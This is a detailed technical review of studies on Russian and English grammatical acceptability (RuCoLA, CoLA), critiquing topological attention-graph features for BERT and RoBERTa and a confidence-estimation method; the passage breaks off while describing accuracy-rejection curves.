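*RuCoLA* (Mikhailov, Shamardina and colleagues, 2022) contains 13,445 Russian sentences, of which 9,837 are in-domain. Most of the in-domain sentences come from linguistics textbooks and papers, with the original authors' judgments, and 1,444 come from grammar tasks in Russia's school-leaving exam. They are split into 7,869 for training, 983 for development and 985 for a hidden test set, with the same mix of sources and error types in each.

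The out-of-domain part of RuCoLA has 3,608 sentences, half for development and half hidden. They were produced by nine machine translation and paraphrasing models, whereas CoLA's out-of-domain examples come from other linguists. Crowd workers judged whether these sentences were acceptable, and 30 students of linguistics and philology then checked the rejected ones and chose an error type for each. About 75% of the in-domain sentences are acceptable, compared with 65% of the machine-generated ones.

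There are four error types. The counts below are approximate, because Mikhailov and colleagues give them as percentages.

| Type | Typical errors | Example | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Agreement, word order, missing words | "Girls, let's go to the store!" with a singular "let's" | 1,340 | 520 |
| Semantics | Negation, tense, verbs that do not fit their arguments | "Tomorrow we hear the opera" | 1,010 | 150 |
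| Morphology | Badly formed or non-existent words | "krasivshe" for "more beautiful" | 165 | 125 |
| Hallucination | Nonsense, repetition, half-finished translations | "Luke stops luck from doing this" | 0 | 480 |

Semantic errors are hard even for people to detect. Mikhailov and colleagues had 16 students judge the hidden in-domain sentences and half of the machine-generated ones. The students' combined votes caught at least 80% of the errors of every other type, but only 57.1% of the semantic ones. Their overall Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.63.

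### Chordality and matching number

Proskurina and colleagues took over the three families of features from earlier work and added two new graph properties, chordality and the matching number. They illustrate both with an attention map for the CoLA sentence "John sang beautifully". Taking the larger of the two weights for each pair of tokens gives:

| Pair | Larger weight |
|---|---|
| John, sang | 0.59 |
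| CLS, beautifully | 0.32 |
| sang, beautifully | 0.29 |
| CLS, SEP | 0.28 |
| John, beautifully | 0.25 |
| sang, SEP | 0.17 |
| CLS, sang | 0.15 |
| beautifully, SEP | 0.15 |
| John, SEP | 0.07 |
| CLS, John | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.1, the graph keeps the first eight edges.

A matching is a set of edges that share no tokens, and the **matching number** is the size of the largest such set. Here it is 2, because pairing "John" with "sang" and CLS with SEP leaves only "beautifully", which has no token left to pair with.

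A graph is **chordal** if every ring of four or more tokens has a shortcut, which is an edge between two tokens that are not neighbours on the ring. The feature is 1 for a chordal graph and 0 otherwise. The ring SEP–beautifully–sang–CLS has two shortcuts, from SEP to "sang" and from "beautifully" to CLS, and the graph is chordal. At a threshold of 0.16, the last two of the eight edges disappear, which leaves the ring sang–beautifully–CLS–SEP without a shortcut, so the graph is no longer chordal.

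The matching number distinguishes a chain from a star, which the component bars cannot do. A star has a matching number of 1 because all its edges meet at the centre, while a chain of ten tokens has a matching number of 5. But at low thresholds nearly every pair of tokens has an edge, so the matching number is half the number of tokens, rounded down. Chordality is also uninformative at the extremes, because a graph with no edges and a graph with every possible edge are both chordal.

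The computed matching number may also sometimes be too low, because Proskurina and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which normally adds edges one by one and never removes any. In a chain of four tokens, such an algorithm may pick the middle edge first and stop at 1, although the true matching number is 2.

Proskurina and colleagues suggest that chordality could carry information about subject–verb–object triplets, and that the edges of a maximum matching could correspond to segments of the sentence, such as subordinate clauses and participial phrases. They did not test either idea, which would require comparing the features with the sentences' syntactic structure. They show that the two features together improve some scores, and they take this as proof that the features capture linguistic information. But a feature can help predict the label without corresponding to any unit of syntax,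 and the experiments do not separate the effects of the two features.

### Scores in both languages

For each language, Proskurina and colleagues used a BERT-base model with 144 heads and a large RoBERTa model with 384. They fine-tuned each for five epochs, then compressed the features of the frozen and fine-tuned versions into at most 200 principal components and trained a logistic regression on them. "TDA+" below means the usual features plus the two new ones. All scores are MCCs on the public development sets.

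| Model and classifier | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, out-of-domain | Frozen, in-domain | Frozen, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | 0.634 | 0.561 | 0.039 | 0.124 |
| with TDA | 0.649 | 0.548 | 0.484 | 0.335 |
| with TDA+ | 0.726 | 0.556 | 0.543 | 0.369 |
| English RoBERTa | 0.692 | 0.637 | 0.317 | 0.362 |
| with TDA | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.543 | 0.464 |
| with TDA+ | 0.695 | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.476 |
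| Russian BERT | 0.420 | 0.438 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| with TDA | 0.440 | 0.447 | 0.314 | 0.253 |
| with TDA+ | 0.478 | 0.440 | 0.331 | 0.270 |
| Russian RoBERTa | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.313 | 0.241 |
| with TDA | 0.581 | 0.584 | 0.374 | 0.343 |
| with TDA+ | 0.594 | 0.558 | 0.391 | 0.358 |

The features improve frozen models in every case. In domain, they raise frozen English BERT from 0.039 to 0.543 and frozen Russian BERT from 0.079 to 0.331. The English gain is twice as large, but RuCoLA is also harder for BERT after fine-tuning. Frozen BERT with the features reaches 86% of the fine-tuned model's score in English and 79% in Russian in domain, and 66% and 62% out of domain. The attention graphs of the two frozen BERT models therefore seem about equally informative, relative to what each model can learn.

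The frozen RoBERTa models have a higher baseline, above 0.3 in domain. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that large models already show grammatical knowledge before fine-tuning. Since the large models are RoBERTa and the small ones are BERT, size may not be the only reason for the difference.

With fine-tuned models, TDA+ raises the in-domain score by up to 0.092 in English and 0.064 in Russian. Out of domain, its effect ranges from −0.033 to +0.028 and averages about zero. Adding the two new features to the fine-tuned models' other features raises all four in-domain scores but lowers three of the four out-of-domain scores. With frozen models, the new features raise the out-of-domain scores too, by 0.012 to 0.034.

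Tuning also inflates the in-domain scores, because Proskurina and colleagues kept the settings with the highest in-domain MCC. They tried 60 combinations of 20 numbers of components and three strengths of regularisation, which limits how large the coefficients can get.

### An inconsistent baseline for Russian RoBERTa

The 0.064 gain for Russian RoBERTa is probably an error. The published baseline has an accuracy of 83.5% in domain and 79.3% out of domain, with an MCC of 0.530 on both. Mikhailov and colleagues report the same four numbers, after rounding, for the same model on the hidden test sets, as averages of ten runs. The table of development scores therefore seems to list test scores for the baseline.

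The published baseline score for Russian RoBERTa is also inconsistent with the paper's recall figures. Recall is the share of sentences in a group that the classifier labels correctly, and the recalls and group sizes together determine the MCC. For Russian RoBERTa on its own, they imply an MCC of about 0.60 in domain and 0.59 out of domain, well above the published 0.530. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of 0.594 and 0.558 for its TDA+ classifier, and the in-domain scores of 0.420 and 0.478 for Russian BERT. On this evidence, the topological features make no difference to Russian RoBERTa in domain and lower its out-of-domain score by about 0.03.

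### Hidden test scores

An appendix gives scores on the hidden test sets, which nobody could have used to choose settings.

| Model | Hidden test set | Fine-tuned model | With TDA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT | CoLA, out-of-domain | 0.509 | 0.469 |
| English RoBERTa | CoLA, out-of-domain | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| Russian BERT | RuCoLA, expert | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Russian BERT | RuCoLA, machine | 0.44 | 0.42 |
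| Russian RoBERTa | RuCoLA, expert | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Russian RoBERTa | RuCoLA, machine | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Proskurina and colleagues describe both Russian sets as out-of-domain, but RuCoLA's out-of-domain sentences are all machine-generated. In the dataset's repository, RussianNLP's *RuCoLA*, "expert-written" refers to the sentences from linguistic publications, so the "expert" set is almost certainly the in-domain test set.

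Russian BERT's gain shrinks from 0.058 on the development sentences, which were used for tuning, to 0.02 on the hidden test sentences, even though both sets come from the same sources in the same proportions. The most likely explanation is that tuning inflated the development figure, although chance could account for some of the difference.

Across the six comparisons, TDA+ raises the score twice, lowers it three times and leaves it unchanged once. The English test set has only 533 sentences, so neither the fall of 0.040 nor the rise of 0.008 is strong evidence. But the table does not support the paper's claim that topological classifiers outperform fine-tuning.

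*QFrCoLA* (2025), which introduced a corpus of Quebec French, also found no advantage over BERT for LA-TDA, a classifier with the same name as Proskurina and colleagues' published code. On CoLA, LA-TDA scored 0.633 in domain and 0.532 out of domain, against 0.639 and 0.544 for BERT. These differences are negligible, since each score has a spread of about 0.03. On the Swedish corpus DaLAJ, both methods scored 0.411 on the development set.

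### Recall by error type

The overall scores could still hide gains on particular types of error. Proskurina and colleagues therefore calculated recall on each error type for each fine-tuned BERT model and its TDA+ classifier. This table gives the average of the in-domain and out-of-domain percentages.

| Sentences | Russian BERT | With TDA+ | English BERT | With TDA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 92.1 | 80.6 | 94.3 | 84.5 |
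| Syntax | 55.7 | 76.6 | 55.6 | 73.0 |
| Semantics | 25.0 | 46.6 | 63.0 | 76.3 |
| Morphology | 20.0 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 82.5 |
| Hallucination | 53.9 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 78.8 |

In Russian, the TDA+ classifier detects far more errors of every type than BERT does, and its recall on morphological errors is more than twice as high. But it wrongly rejects 19.4% of acceptable sentences, compared with 7.9% for BERT.

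The morphology figure rests on few sentences. In-domain recall for this group is 12.5% for BERT and 56.2% with TDA+, and the corresponding figures for RoBERTa are 50.0% and 31.2%. All four are multiples of one sixteenth, which fits a group of 16 sentences, and the published proportions of error types give about the same number. On that count, BERT caught 2 of the 16 errors and the TDA+ classifier caught 9. The out-of-domain percentages fit a group of 64 sentences, where the number of errors caught rises from 17 to 33. A simple average of the two recalls gives the 16 sentences as much weight as the 64. When the groups are pooled, the number caught rises from 19 to 42 out of 80, which is still a large increase.

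Proskurina and colleagues read the out-of-domain sentences whose errors only the TDA+ classifier had caught. The errors were mostly short, with at most three tokens, and non-existent words were the most common. One sentence had "ekhaj", a non-standard form of the command "go". Another, "V etom lesu vodyatsya volki" ("Wolves live in this forest"), supposedly has the wrong word order but looks like ordinary Russian. At least some of the extra errors caught may therefore come from doubtful labels. Both classifiers missed agreement errors between distant words and errors in long sentences that mix several grammatical phenomena.

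### The effect of a shifted cut-off

A classifier scores each sentence and accepts those above a cut-off. If the cut-off goes up, the classifier rejects more sentences of every kind, so recall rises for every error type and falls for acceptable sentences, even though the classifier is no better at telling acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. The Russian results have the same pattern.

Mikhailov and colleagues tested a Russian GPT-type model that accepts a sentence if its probability, adjusted for length, is high enough. It caught 63.1% of the semantic errors, more than the students did, but accepted only 36.5% of the acceptable sentences. Its overall MCC was 0.27, compared with the students' 0.63.

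A rough calculation shows how much of Russian BERT's improvement a shifted cut-off can explain. Suppose that the scores within each group of sentences follow a bell curve, and that all the curves have the same width. If the cut-off rises by s widths, the recall for an error type becomes

new recall = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old recall) + s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The change in recall on acceptable sentences determines s. Out of domain, this recall falls from 90.3% to 75.0%, so s = Φ⁻¹(0.903) − Φ⁻¹(0.750) = 0.62. The next table compares the recalls this predicts with those of the TDA+ classifier.

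| Out-of-domain errors | Russian BERT | BERT with a shifted cut-off (predicted) | TDA+ classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 55.4 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| Semantics | 25.9 | 49.1 | 48.1 |
| Morphology | 26.6 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Hallucination | 53.9 | 76.5 | 73.9 |

The prediction uses no topological features, yet it comes within three points for every type. It also explains why morphology and semantics gain the most. BERT misses most errors of these two types, and many probably score just above its cut-off, where a small shift is enough to catch them.

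The shift doesn't quite explain the in-domain results. It predicts 72.8% for syntax and 40.2% for semantics, while the TDA+ classifier reaches 75.4% and 45.0%. It also predicts that the classifier will catch about 4 of the 16 morphology sentences, but the classifier catches 9. Some of the difference may be a real improvement, but Proskurina and colleagues used these same sentences to choose the settings.

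The cut-offs probably differ because the logistic regression weights the two classes to make up for the smaller number of unacceptable sentences, and Proskurina and colleagues also used MCC to adjust the decision threshold. They do not say whether the fine-tuned models got the same adjustment. A fair test would move BERT's cut-off until BERT correctly accepted as many sentences as the TDA+ classifier, and then compare recall for each error type.

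### The same comparison with Russian RoBERTa

Russian RoBERTa comes close to such a test, because it and its TDA+ classifier accept almost the same share of acceptable sentences.

| Sentences | RoBERTa, in-domain | With TDA+ | RoBERTa, out-of-domain | With TDA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 95.9 | 96.3 | 90.9 | 89.9 |
| Syntax | 70.9 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 71.4 |
| Semantics | 37.0 | 34.0 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
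| Morphology | 50.0 | 31.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Hallucination | – | – | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The large gains disappear, and the features raise recall only on in-domain syntax, by 1.5 points. They lower it slightly almost everywhere else. The fall from 50.0% to 31.2% in morphology is a difference of only three sentences. When Mikhailov and colleagues fine-tuned this model ten times, its recall on the hidden test set typically varied by 3 to 4 points between runs for syntax, semantics and morphology, so most of the changes in the table are too small to interpret.

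The change in cut-off explains most of Russian BERT's gain, and RoBERTa, whose cut-off hardly changes, shows no gain. The features may still help a weaker model and add nothing to a stronger one.

### How the English errors got Russian labels

CoLA has no error types of its own, so Proskurina and colleagues used annotations from Warstadt and Bowman, which mark three kinds of violation in the development sentences. They matched each kind to a Russian error type and counted all other unacceptable sentences as syntactic errors. The last column of the table below shows where the same errors would probably fall under RuCoLA's own definitions.

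| English annotation | Sentences | Example | Type assigned | Type under RuCoLA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra or missing word | 65 | John put under the bathtub | Hallucination | Syntax |
| Inflection or agreement | 62 | Us love they | Morphology | Mostly syntax |
| Semantic violation | 31 | It tries to leave the country | Semantics | Semantics |
| None of these | about 180 | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | Syntax | Mostly syntax |

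The English "hallucinations" are textbook examples that linguists wrote to illustrate a rule, so they have little in common with garbled machine output. The two morphology groups hardly overlap either. RuCoLA counts agreement errors as syntax and reserves morphology for badly formed or non-existent words. Warstadt and colleagues deliberately left invented words out of CoLA. The recall scores on morphology, 69.4% for English BERT and 20.0% for Russian BERT, therefore measure performance on two different tasks.

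The English semantic group is small and includes fairly obvious clashes, such as "many information". Many of the Russian semantic examples depend on subtle choices between indefinite pronouns or verb forms, which may be why the students missed so many of them.

The English recalls for acceptable sentences also seem to contain a mistake. For three of the four English TDA+ results, the published recall is identical to the classifier's overall accuracy and too low to fit the other figures. The accuracy and MCC of English BERT's TDA+ classifier imply that it accepted about 91% of the acceptable sentences in domain and 87% out of domain, which gives an average of about 89%, not 84.5%. A shifted cut-off can again explain the whole out-of-domain increase in detected errors. With that shift, BERT would be expected to catch 72% of the unacceptable sentences, while the TDA+ classifier catches about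 69%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the Russian classifier is more sensitive to syntactic violations than the English one, but the published increases differ only slightly, at 20.9 points in Russian and 17.4 in English. The comparison also favours Russian because its syntax category includes agreement errors and missing words, while the English one does not. If these are counted as syntactic errors in English too, the share detected rises from roughly 61% with BERT to 76% with TDA+, compared with 56% to 77% in Russian. The two TDA+ classifiers then detect syntactic errors about equally often, and the Russian gain is larger mainly because Russian BERT starts lower.

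## What fine-tuning changes and which heads matter in the Russian and English models

Proskurina and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes the attention maps in each layer, and used the weights of their topological classifier to rank the heads. In Russian BERT, fine-tuning changes the graph features increasingly from the bottom layer to the top, and the useful features come from the middle and higher layers. In English BERT, the main changes and the most useful features are both near the top. These results show where the classifier can find useful information, but they do not show whether BERT itself depends on the heads singled out, because Proskurina and colleagues did not switch off any heads.

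### Two measures of change

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence compares the attention weights directly. Let P be one token's row of the attention map in the frozen model, Q the same row after fine-tuning, and R the average of the two. Then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ) + ½ Σ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / rⱼ)

This is 0 if the rows are identical and 0.693 if they have no overlap. Averaging over all tokens, heads and sentences gives one number per layer.

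Feature distance compares the attention graphs instead. For one feature of one head, such as the number of edges at a threshold of 0.1, each sentence has a value before fine-tuning and a value after it. The distance is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two lists of values. It is 0 if the lists are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are uncorrelated. Proskurina and colleagues average this distance over all features and heads in a layer.

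The two measures respond to different changes. Here is an invented attention row for "dog" in "The dog barked", with two possible results of fine-tuning. A link to "dog" counts only if its weight is at least 0.1, and no other token attends to "dog" that strongly.

| Model | CLS | The | dog | barked | SEP | Links at 0.1 | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 3 | – |
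| Fine-tuned, version A | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Fine-tuned, version B | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.046 |

In version A, two small weights fall below the threshold, so "dog" loses two of its three links, even though the divergence is less than half a percent of its maximum. In version B, the divergence is 15 times larger, but the links stay the same.

Feature distance is unaffected by a change that shifts a feature by the same amount in every sentence. For example, if the edge counts of four sentences go from 3, 5, 6 and 8 to 1, 3, 4 and 6, the old and new counts are perfectly correlated, so the distance is 0.

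The distance can also exaggerate small changes in features that rarely vary. Suppose a head's graph is chordal for all but one of the 516 out-of-domain English sentences both before and after fine-tuning, but the exception is a different sentence each time. The distance is then about 1, although the feature's value changed for only two sentences.

### Layer profiles

Proskurina and colleagues computed both measures on the out-of-domain development sentences. In Russian BERT, feature distance rises steadily from the lowest layer to the highest. In English BERT, the most noticeable changes are in the last four of the 12 layers. In the large RoBERTa models, the rise is also steady in Russian, and the main changes in English are also in the higher layers.

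Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works differently in the two models, but language may not be the cause. The two BERT models were pretrained on different data, and the corpora contain different kinds of errors. The measurements also used linguists' example sentences for English but machine-generated sentences for Russian.

The two measures disagree most in the first six layers, where feature distance detects changes that barely affect the JS divergence. Proskurina and colleagues see this as an advantage of the topological features. The invented row shows how such a disagreement can arise, but the chordality example shows that it can also arise when almost nothing has changed. A breakdown by feature would show which explanation fits, but Proskurina and colleagues report only averages.

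### Acceptable and unacceptable sentences

Proskurina and colleagues found that fine-tuning on acceptability labels changes the attention graphs of unacceptable sentences about as much as those of acceptable ones. The feature-distance curves for the two groups almost coincide, and the type of error makes little difference.

This suggests that fine-tuning changes attention in much the same way whether or not a sentence contains an error. But the measure would miss some of the changes that matter most for classification. If fine-tuning added exactly two components to one head's graph for every unacceptable sentence and didn't change the graphs for acceptable ones, the head would become much better at separating the two groups. Its distance for that feature would still be 0 within each group, because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Averaging also hides changes in single heads.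 If the distance for one of a layer's 12 heads rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the layer's average rises by only 0.05.

In the higher layers of the Russian models, the JS divergence between the frozen and fine-tuned attention weights is larger for syntactic errors and hallucinations than for other sentences. In English, fine-tuning changes the attention weights less for sentences with syntactic and semantic errors than for others. The Russian training data contain no hallucinations, so the larger divergence for them cannot come from training on labelled examples. It may come from a property of machine-generated nonsense, such as repeated words.

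### Earlier and later studies of fine-tuning

The English profile agrees with two earlier studies of BERT, neither of which included acceptability. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, introduced the JS measure that Proskurina and colleagues use. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT on sentiment, paraphrase and inference tasks, and found that attention changed drastically in the last layers but little in the lower and middle ones. Kovaleva and colleagues had already compared attention maps by cosine similarity and found that, for most of their tasks, the last two layers changed the most.

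Hao and colleagues also tested how much the changes in each layer matter. They restored one layer of a fine-tuned model to its pretrained state and measured how far the model's final output vectors moved. Restoring any single layer up to layer 10 of 24 had little effect. The same experiment on Russian BERT would show whether the changes in its lower layers affect its acceptability judgments or are only a side effect of training.

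The contrast between Russian and English could also be partly a difference between individual runs, since Proskurina and colleagues report no repeated runs. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. On the two largest datasets, attention differed between the two models mainly in the last layers, but on a paraphrase dataset of 5,800 sentence pairs, it differed from about the ninth layer upward. CoLA and RuCoLA, with about 8,000 training sentences each, are much closer in size to the paraphrase dataset.

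Neither measure shows which tokens gain attention, and earlier studies disagree about this. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, interprets the changes that Kovaleva and colleagues found as a shift toward SEP. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports that attention to SEP drops in the final layers.

More recent work suggests that large changes in attention do not reliably indicate which parts of a model matter most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four GPT-type models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much each layer's attention weights changed and estimated how much the output would suffer if a given connection carried the signal from an input with its key words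 masked. The layers with the largest changes in attention were often not those with the most important connections. To check the estimates, they replaced the signals and found that this hurt performance far more for the connections estimated to be most important than for random ones.

These models use only earlier words as context and had different tasks, so the result may not apply to BERT and acceptability judgments. But it is a good reason not to treat a layer's feature distance as a measure of its importance.

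Layer averages can also hide what individual heads do. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks specific kinds of attention in a model fine-tuned to judge a document's relevance to a search query. Attention between the query and the document increased in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words increased in layers 8 to 19 and decreased in higher layers, with large differences between heads in the same layer. A comparable study of acceptability could track attention between subjects and verbs.

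### From classifier weights to heads

To find out which heads matter, Proskurina and colleagues started from the weights of their topological classifier. This classifier takes principal components as input, so its weights belong to components rather than heads. Because the compression and the classifier are both linear, each feature has a combined weight:

weight of feature f = Σₖ wₖ Cₖf

Here wₖ is the classifier's weight for component k, and Cₖf is the weight of feature f within that component. For example, suppose a feature has weight 0.5 in one component and −0.2 in another, and the classifier gives these components weights of 2 and 3. The feature's overall weight is then 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. Multiplying this weight by the feature's value for a sentence gives the feature's contribution to the classifier's verdict on that sentence.

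A head's importance is the number of its features that are important, although Proskurina and colleagues do not give a cut-off for this. They distinguish two kinds of head:

- **Agreeing heads** contribute most to the classifier's correct predictions.
- **Disagreeing heads** contribute most to its errors.

Both definitions concern the topological classifier. A disagreeing head pushes that classifier toward the wrong answer, but it may be perfectly useful inside BERT.

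Correlated features make such rankings unreliable even after compression into principal components. Compression keeps the weight from shifting arbitrarily between near-duplicates, because identical features get identical weights. But it also splits a signal shared by ten heads into ten small weights, so a head with a weaker signal of its own may rank above all of them.

A feature can also get a large weight without carrying any information about acceptability. A brain-imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates this with two inputs, one equal to the target minus some noise and the other equal to the noise alone. The best prediction is their sum, so both get the same weight, although the second input is unrelated to the target.

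In attention graphs, sentence length could be the noise, since AlMarri proved that the component bars encode it. A head that only measures length could then look important because the classifier uses it to correct for length in another head's features. The brain-imaging study avoids this problem by calculating how strongly each input varies together with the model's prediction, whereas Proskurina and colleagues interpret the weights directly.

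### Which heads rank highest

The most useful features come from the middle and higher layers of Russian BERT, starting at layer 6, but mostly from the last two layers of English BERT. The English result fits Cherniavskii and colleagues' earlier finding that link counts in the last layer dominate the predictions. In both languages, heads in the middle layers contribute more to detecting syntactic and morphological errors.

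The classifier's agreeing and disagreeing heads hardly overlap. The heads in both groups include [11; 10] in Russian BERT and [11; 0] in English BERT. The feature weights are the same for every sentence, so a head's role can change between sentences only if its feature values change.

In Russian, hallucinations have the most disagreeing heads, and Proskurina and colleagues conclude that they are the hardest errors for BERT to distinguish from acceptable sentences. They suggest this is because the training data contain no hallucinations and many hallucinations are well formed but make no sense. However, the recall scores do not support this conclusion, because both Russian BERT and the topological classifier catch a larger share of hallucinations than of morphological or semantic errors. The number of disagreeing heads may partly reflect group size. The out-of-domain data contain more hallucinations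 than semantic or morphological errors, so the classifier misses more hallucinations in total despite its higher recall on them.

Proskurina and colleagues also list the most important feature for three unacceptable Russian sentences, which they translate roughly as follows:

| Error | Translation | Most important feature | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | Recipe of cheps with cheese, maniokom and eggs | Cycles at threshold 0.25 | [9; 5] |
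| Syntax | Of new district building was started | Cycles at threshold 0.1 | [9; 5] |
| Semantics | The store closing at two o'clock yesterday | Distance to the CLS pattern | [11; 0] |

Head [9; 5] ranks highest for two different types of error, so it does not seem to specialise in either. Across the unacceptable Russian sentences, Proskurina and colleagues found that distances to fixed patterns help with word-level errors such as spelling and agreement, while graph counts and barcodes contribute equally to more complicated errors. Two of the three examples do not fit this finding. The top feature is a cycle count for the misspelled recipe and a distance to a fixed pattern for the semantic error.

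The formula here may also make cycle counts look more important than they are, because it multiplies a feature's full value by its weight. Cherniavskii and colleagues subtracted a component's average value before multiplying. Suppose a head has 300 cycles in one sentence and 298 in the average sentence, and the feature's weight is 0.01. The full value gives a contribution of 3, while the difference from the average gives 0.02. The two methods agree if the features already have an average of zero, but Proskurina and colleagues do not mention rescaling them this way.

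Switching off a head would be a more direct test of its importance to BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues did this on other tasks by making a head attend equally to every token. Disabling some heads made the model worse, but on every task, disabling certain others improved it, by up to 1.2 percentage points. They had also found two heads in frozen BERT that linked words with related roles in a sentence, such as "he" and "agitated" in "He was becoming agitated". Disabling either head did not lower accuracy on any task. A head can therefore have a clear linguistic pattern that the fine-tuned model does not need, and head [9; 5] could be another example.

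### Components and the main verb

In both languages, the attention graphs of unacceptable sentences have more connected components than those of acceptable ones at the lowest and highest thresholds. The components are small groups of tokens at the lowest threshold and single tokens at the highest. Proskurina and colleagues infer that the attention weights in unacceptable sentences are all fairly similar. They say that in acceptable sentences, most of the attention tends to go to a single token, usually the main verb.

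This explanation works well for high thresholds but less well for low ones. The next table gives the number of components for three invented attention maps of a ten-token sentence.

| Attention map | Components at 0.05 | Components at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every token attends equally to all ten (0.1 each) | 1 | 10 |
| Every token gives 0.6 to the verb and 0.044 to each other token | 1 | 1 |
| Two groups of five, with 0.2 within a group and 0 between groups | 2 | 10 |

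At a threshold of 0.5, evenly spread attention splits the sentence into single tokens, while attention to the verb keeps it connected. At 0.05, both graphs are connected. Only the third map has extra components at both thresholds, because its tokens attend only within their own group. Nearly even attention could also produce small groups if the lowest threshold were close to the average weight, which is 0.1 for ten tokens and lower for longer sentences. So the pattern at low thresholds may mean that parts of an unacceptable sentence are poorly connected to each other, rather than that its weights are all similar.

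Proskurina and colleagues also point to the average number of links per token in Russian BERT, which tends to be higher for acceptable sentences at a threshold of 0.5. A token can give more than half of its attention to only one token, so the number mostly reflects how many tokens have one dominant target. It does not show whether those tokens share the same target, because ten tokens have nine links whether they form a chain or a star with the verb at its centre.

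These counts also cannot show that the target is the main verb, because they carry no word labels. Proskurina and colleagues do not report how often it was the verb. In fine-tuned English models, Kovaleva and colleagues found that the tokens attracting attention from the whole sentence were almost always CLS or SEP. Nouns, objects and negation words got negligible attention in comparison. Perez and Reinauer's best heads for CoLA also attended mainly to SEP. The claim about verbs may still hold for some heads or for Russian, but testing it would require marking the main verb in each sentence and measuring how much attention it gets.

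### Hard sentences

Proskurina and colleagues also use the classifier's feature weights to find the sentences it classifies with the least confidence. They define confidence as the sum of the absolute feature weights for predicting the acceptable and unacceptable classes. They take a low score to mean that many heads weigh against the correct prediction.

In both languages, the sentences with the lowest scores are usually long, with several clauses, and contain technical terms or names. The Russian example describes a group that wrongly placed the northern limit of the Merrimack River near what is now Lake Winnipesaukee. The English one compares Gould's Bach on the piano with Ross's on the harpsichord.

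A sum of absolute values is an odd way to measure disagreement. If ten heads each contribute +1, the sum is 10. If five contribute +1 and five contribute −1, the sum is still 10. The signed total, which the classifier uses for its prediction, would be 10 in the first case and 0 in the second. A low score therefore shows that the contributions are small, not that they conflict. Proskurina and colleagues do not report whether the classifier makes more mistakes on sentences with low scores.

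## Predicting when an acceptability classifier is wrong

A fine-tuned BERT still misjudges many sentences, and a confidence score could help find them. Kostenok and colleagues (2023, revised September 2024) computed such a score from attention topology in English, Italian and Russian. Proskurina and colleagues had defined confidence as a sum of feature weights but did not report whether low scores go with errors. Kostenok and colleagues tested this link. Features of single attention heads predicted errors about as well as the best standard method, and comparisons between heads did better. However, they probably used the test sentences to choose which heads to compare, which makes the improvement hard to trust.

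### A network that learns confidence

For each language, Kostenok and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model for three epochs. The models correctly classified 85.0% of the English, 86.6% of the Italian and 80.2% of the Russian test sentences. They then froze each model and trained a small two-layer network that takes topological features of a sentence's attention graphs and outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1.

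No dataset lists the correct confidence for each sentence, so they adapted a method from image classification. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, compare it to an exam in which students can buy hints for a small penalty. A sensible student buys hints only when unsure, so the number of hints reveals the student's confidence. For a classifier, a hint is a share of the true label mixed into the prediction:

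p′ = c p + (1 − c)

Here p is the probability that BERT gives to the correct label. At c = 1 the prediction stays as it is, and at c = 0 the true label replaces it. The confidence network learns by minimising

loss = −ln p′ − λ ln c

The first term is large when the mixed prediction is wrong, and the second is the price of the hints. Kostenok and colleagues set λ to 0.01, which gives these losses:

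| Probability of the correct label | Loss at c = 1 | Loss at c = 0.5 | Loss at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.518 | 0.106 |

Full confidence is best in the first row. Low confidence is best in the last row, where BERT is wrong, but also in the middle row, where BERT is right, because the penalty for hints is so small. The ideal confidence c is λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p)), up to a maximum of 1. This is 0.10 for p = 0.90 and 0.01 for p = 0.20. A confidence of 0.10 therefore does not mean that BERT has a 10% chance of being right, although Kostenok and colleagues interpret c as a probability. The score is still useful for ranking sentences.

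DeVries and Taylor warn that the method needs training examples that the classifier gets wrong. Without them, the network starts to give low confidence to easy examples, so they altered their training images to make some harder. Kostenok and colleagues seem to have trained the confidence network on the same sentences as BERT. BERT probably makes few mistakes on those sentences, and Kostenok and colleagues do not mention any remedy.

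### The accuracy-rejection curve

To test a confidence score, Kostenok and colleagues remove the sentences with the lowest confidence step by step and recalculate BERT's accuracy on the rest. If the score is good, this removes the misclassified sentences first, and accuracy rises quickly.

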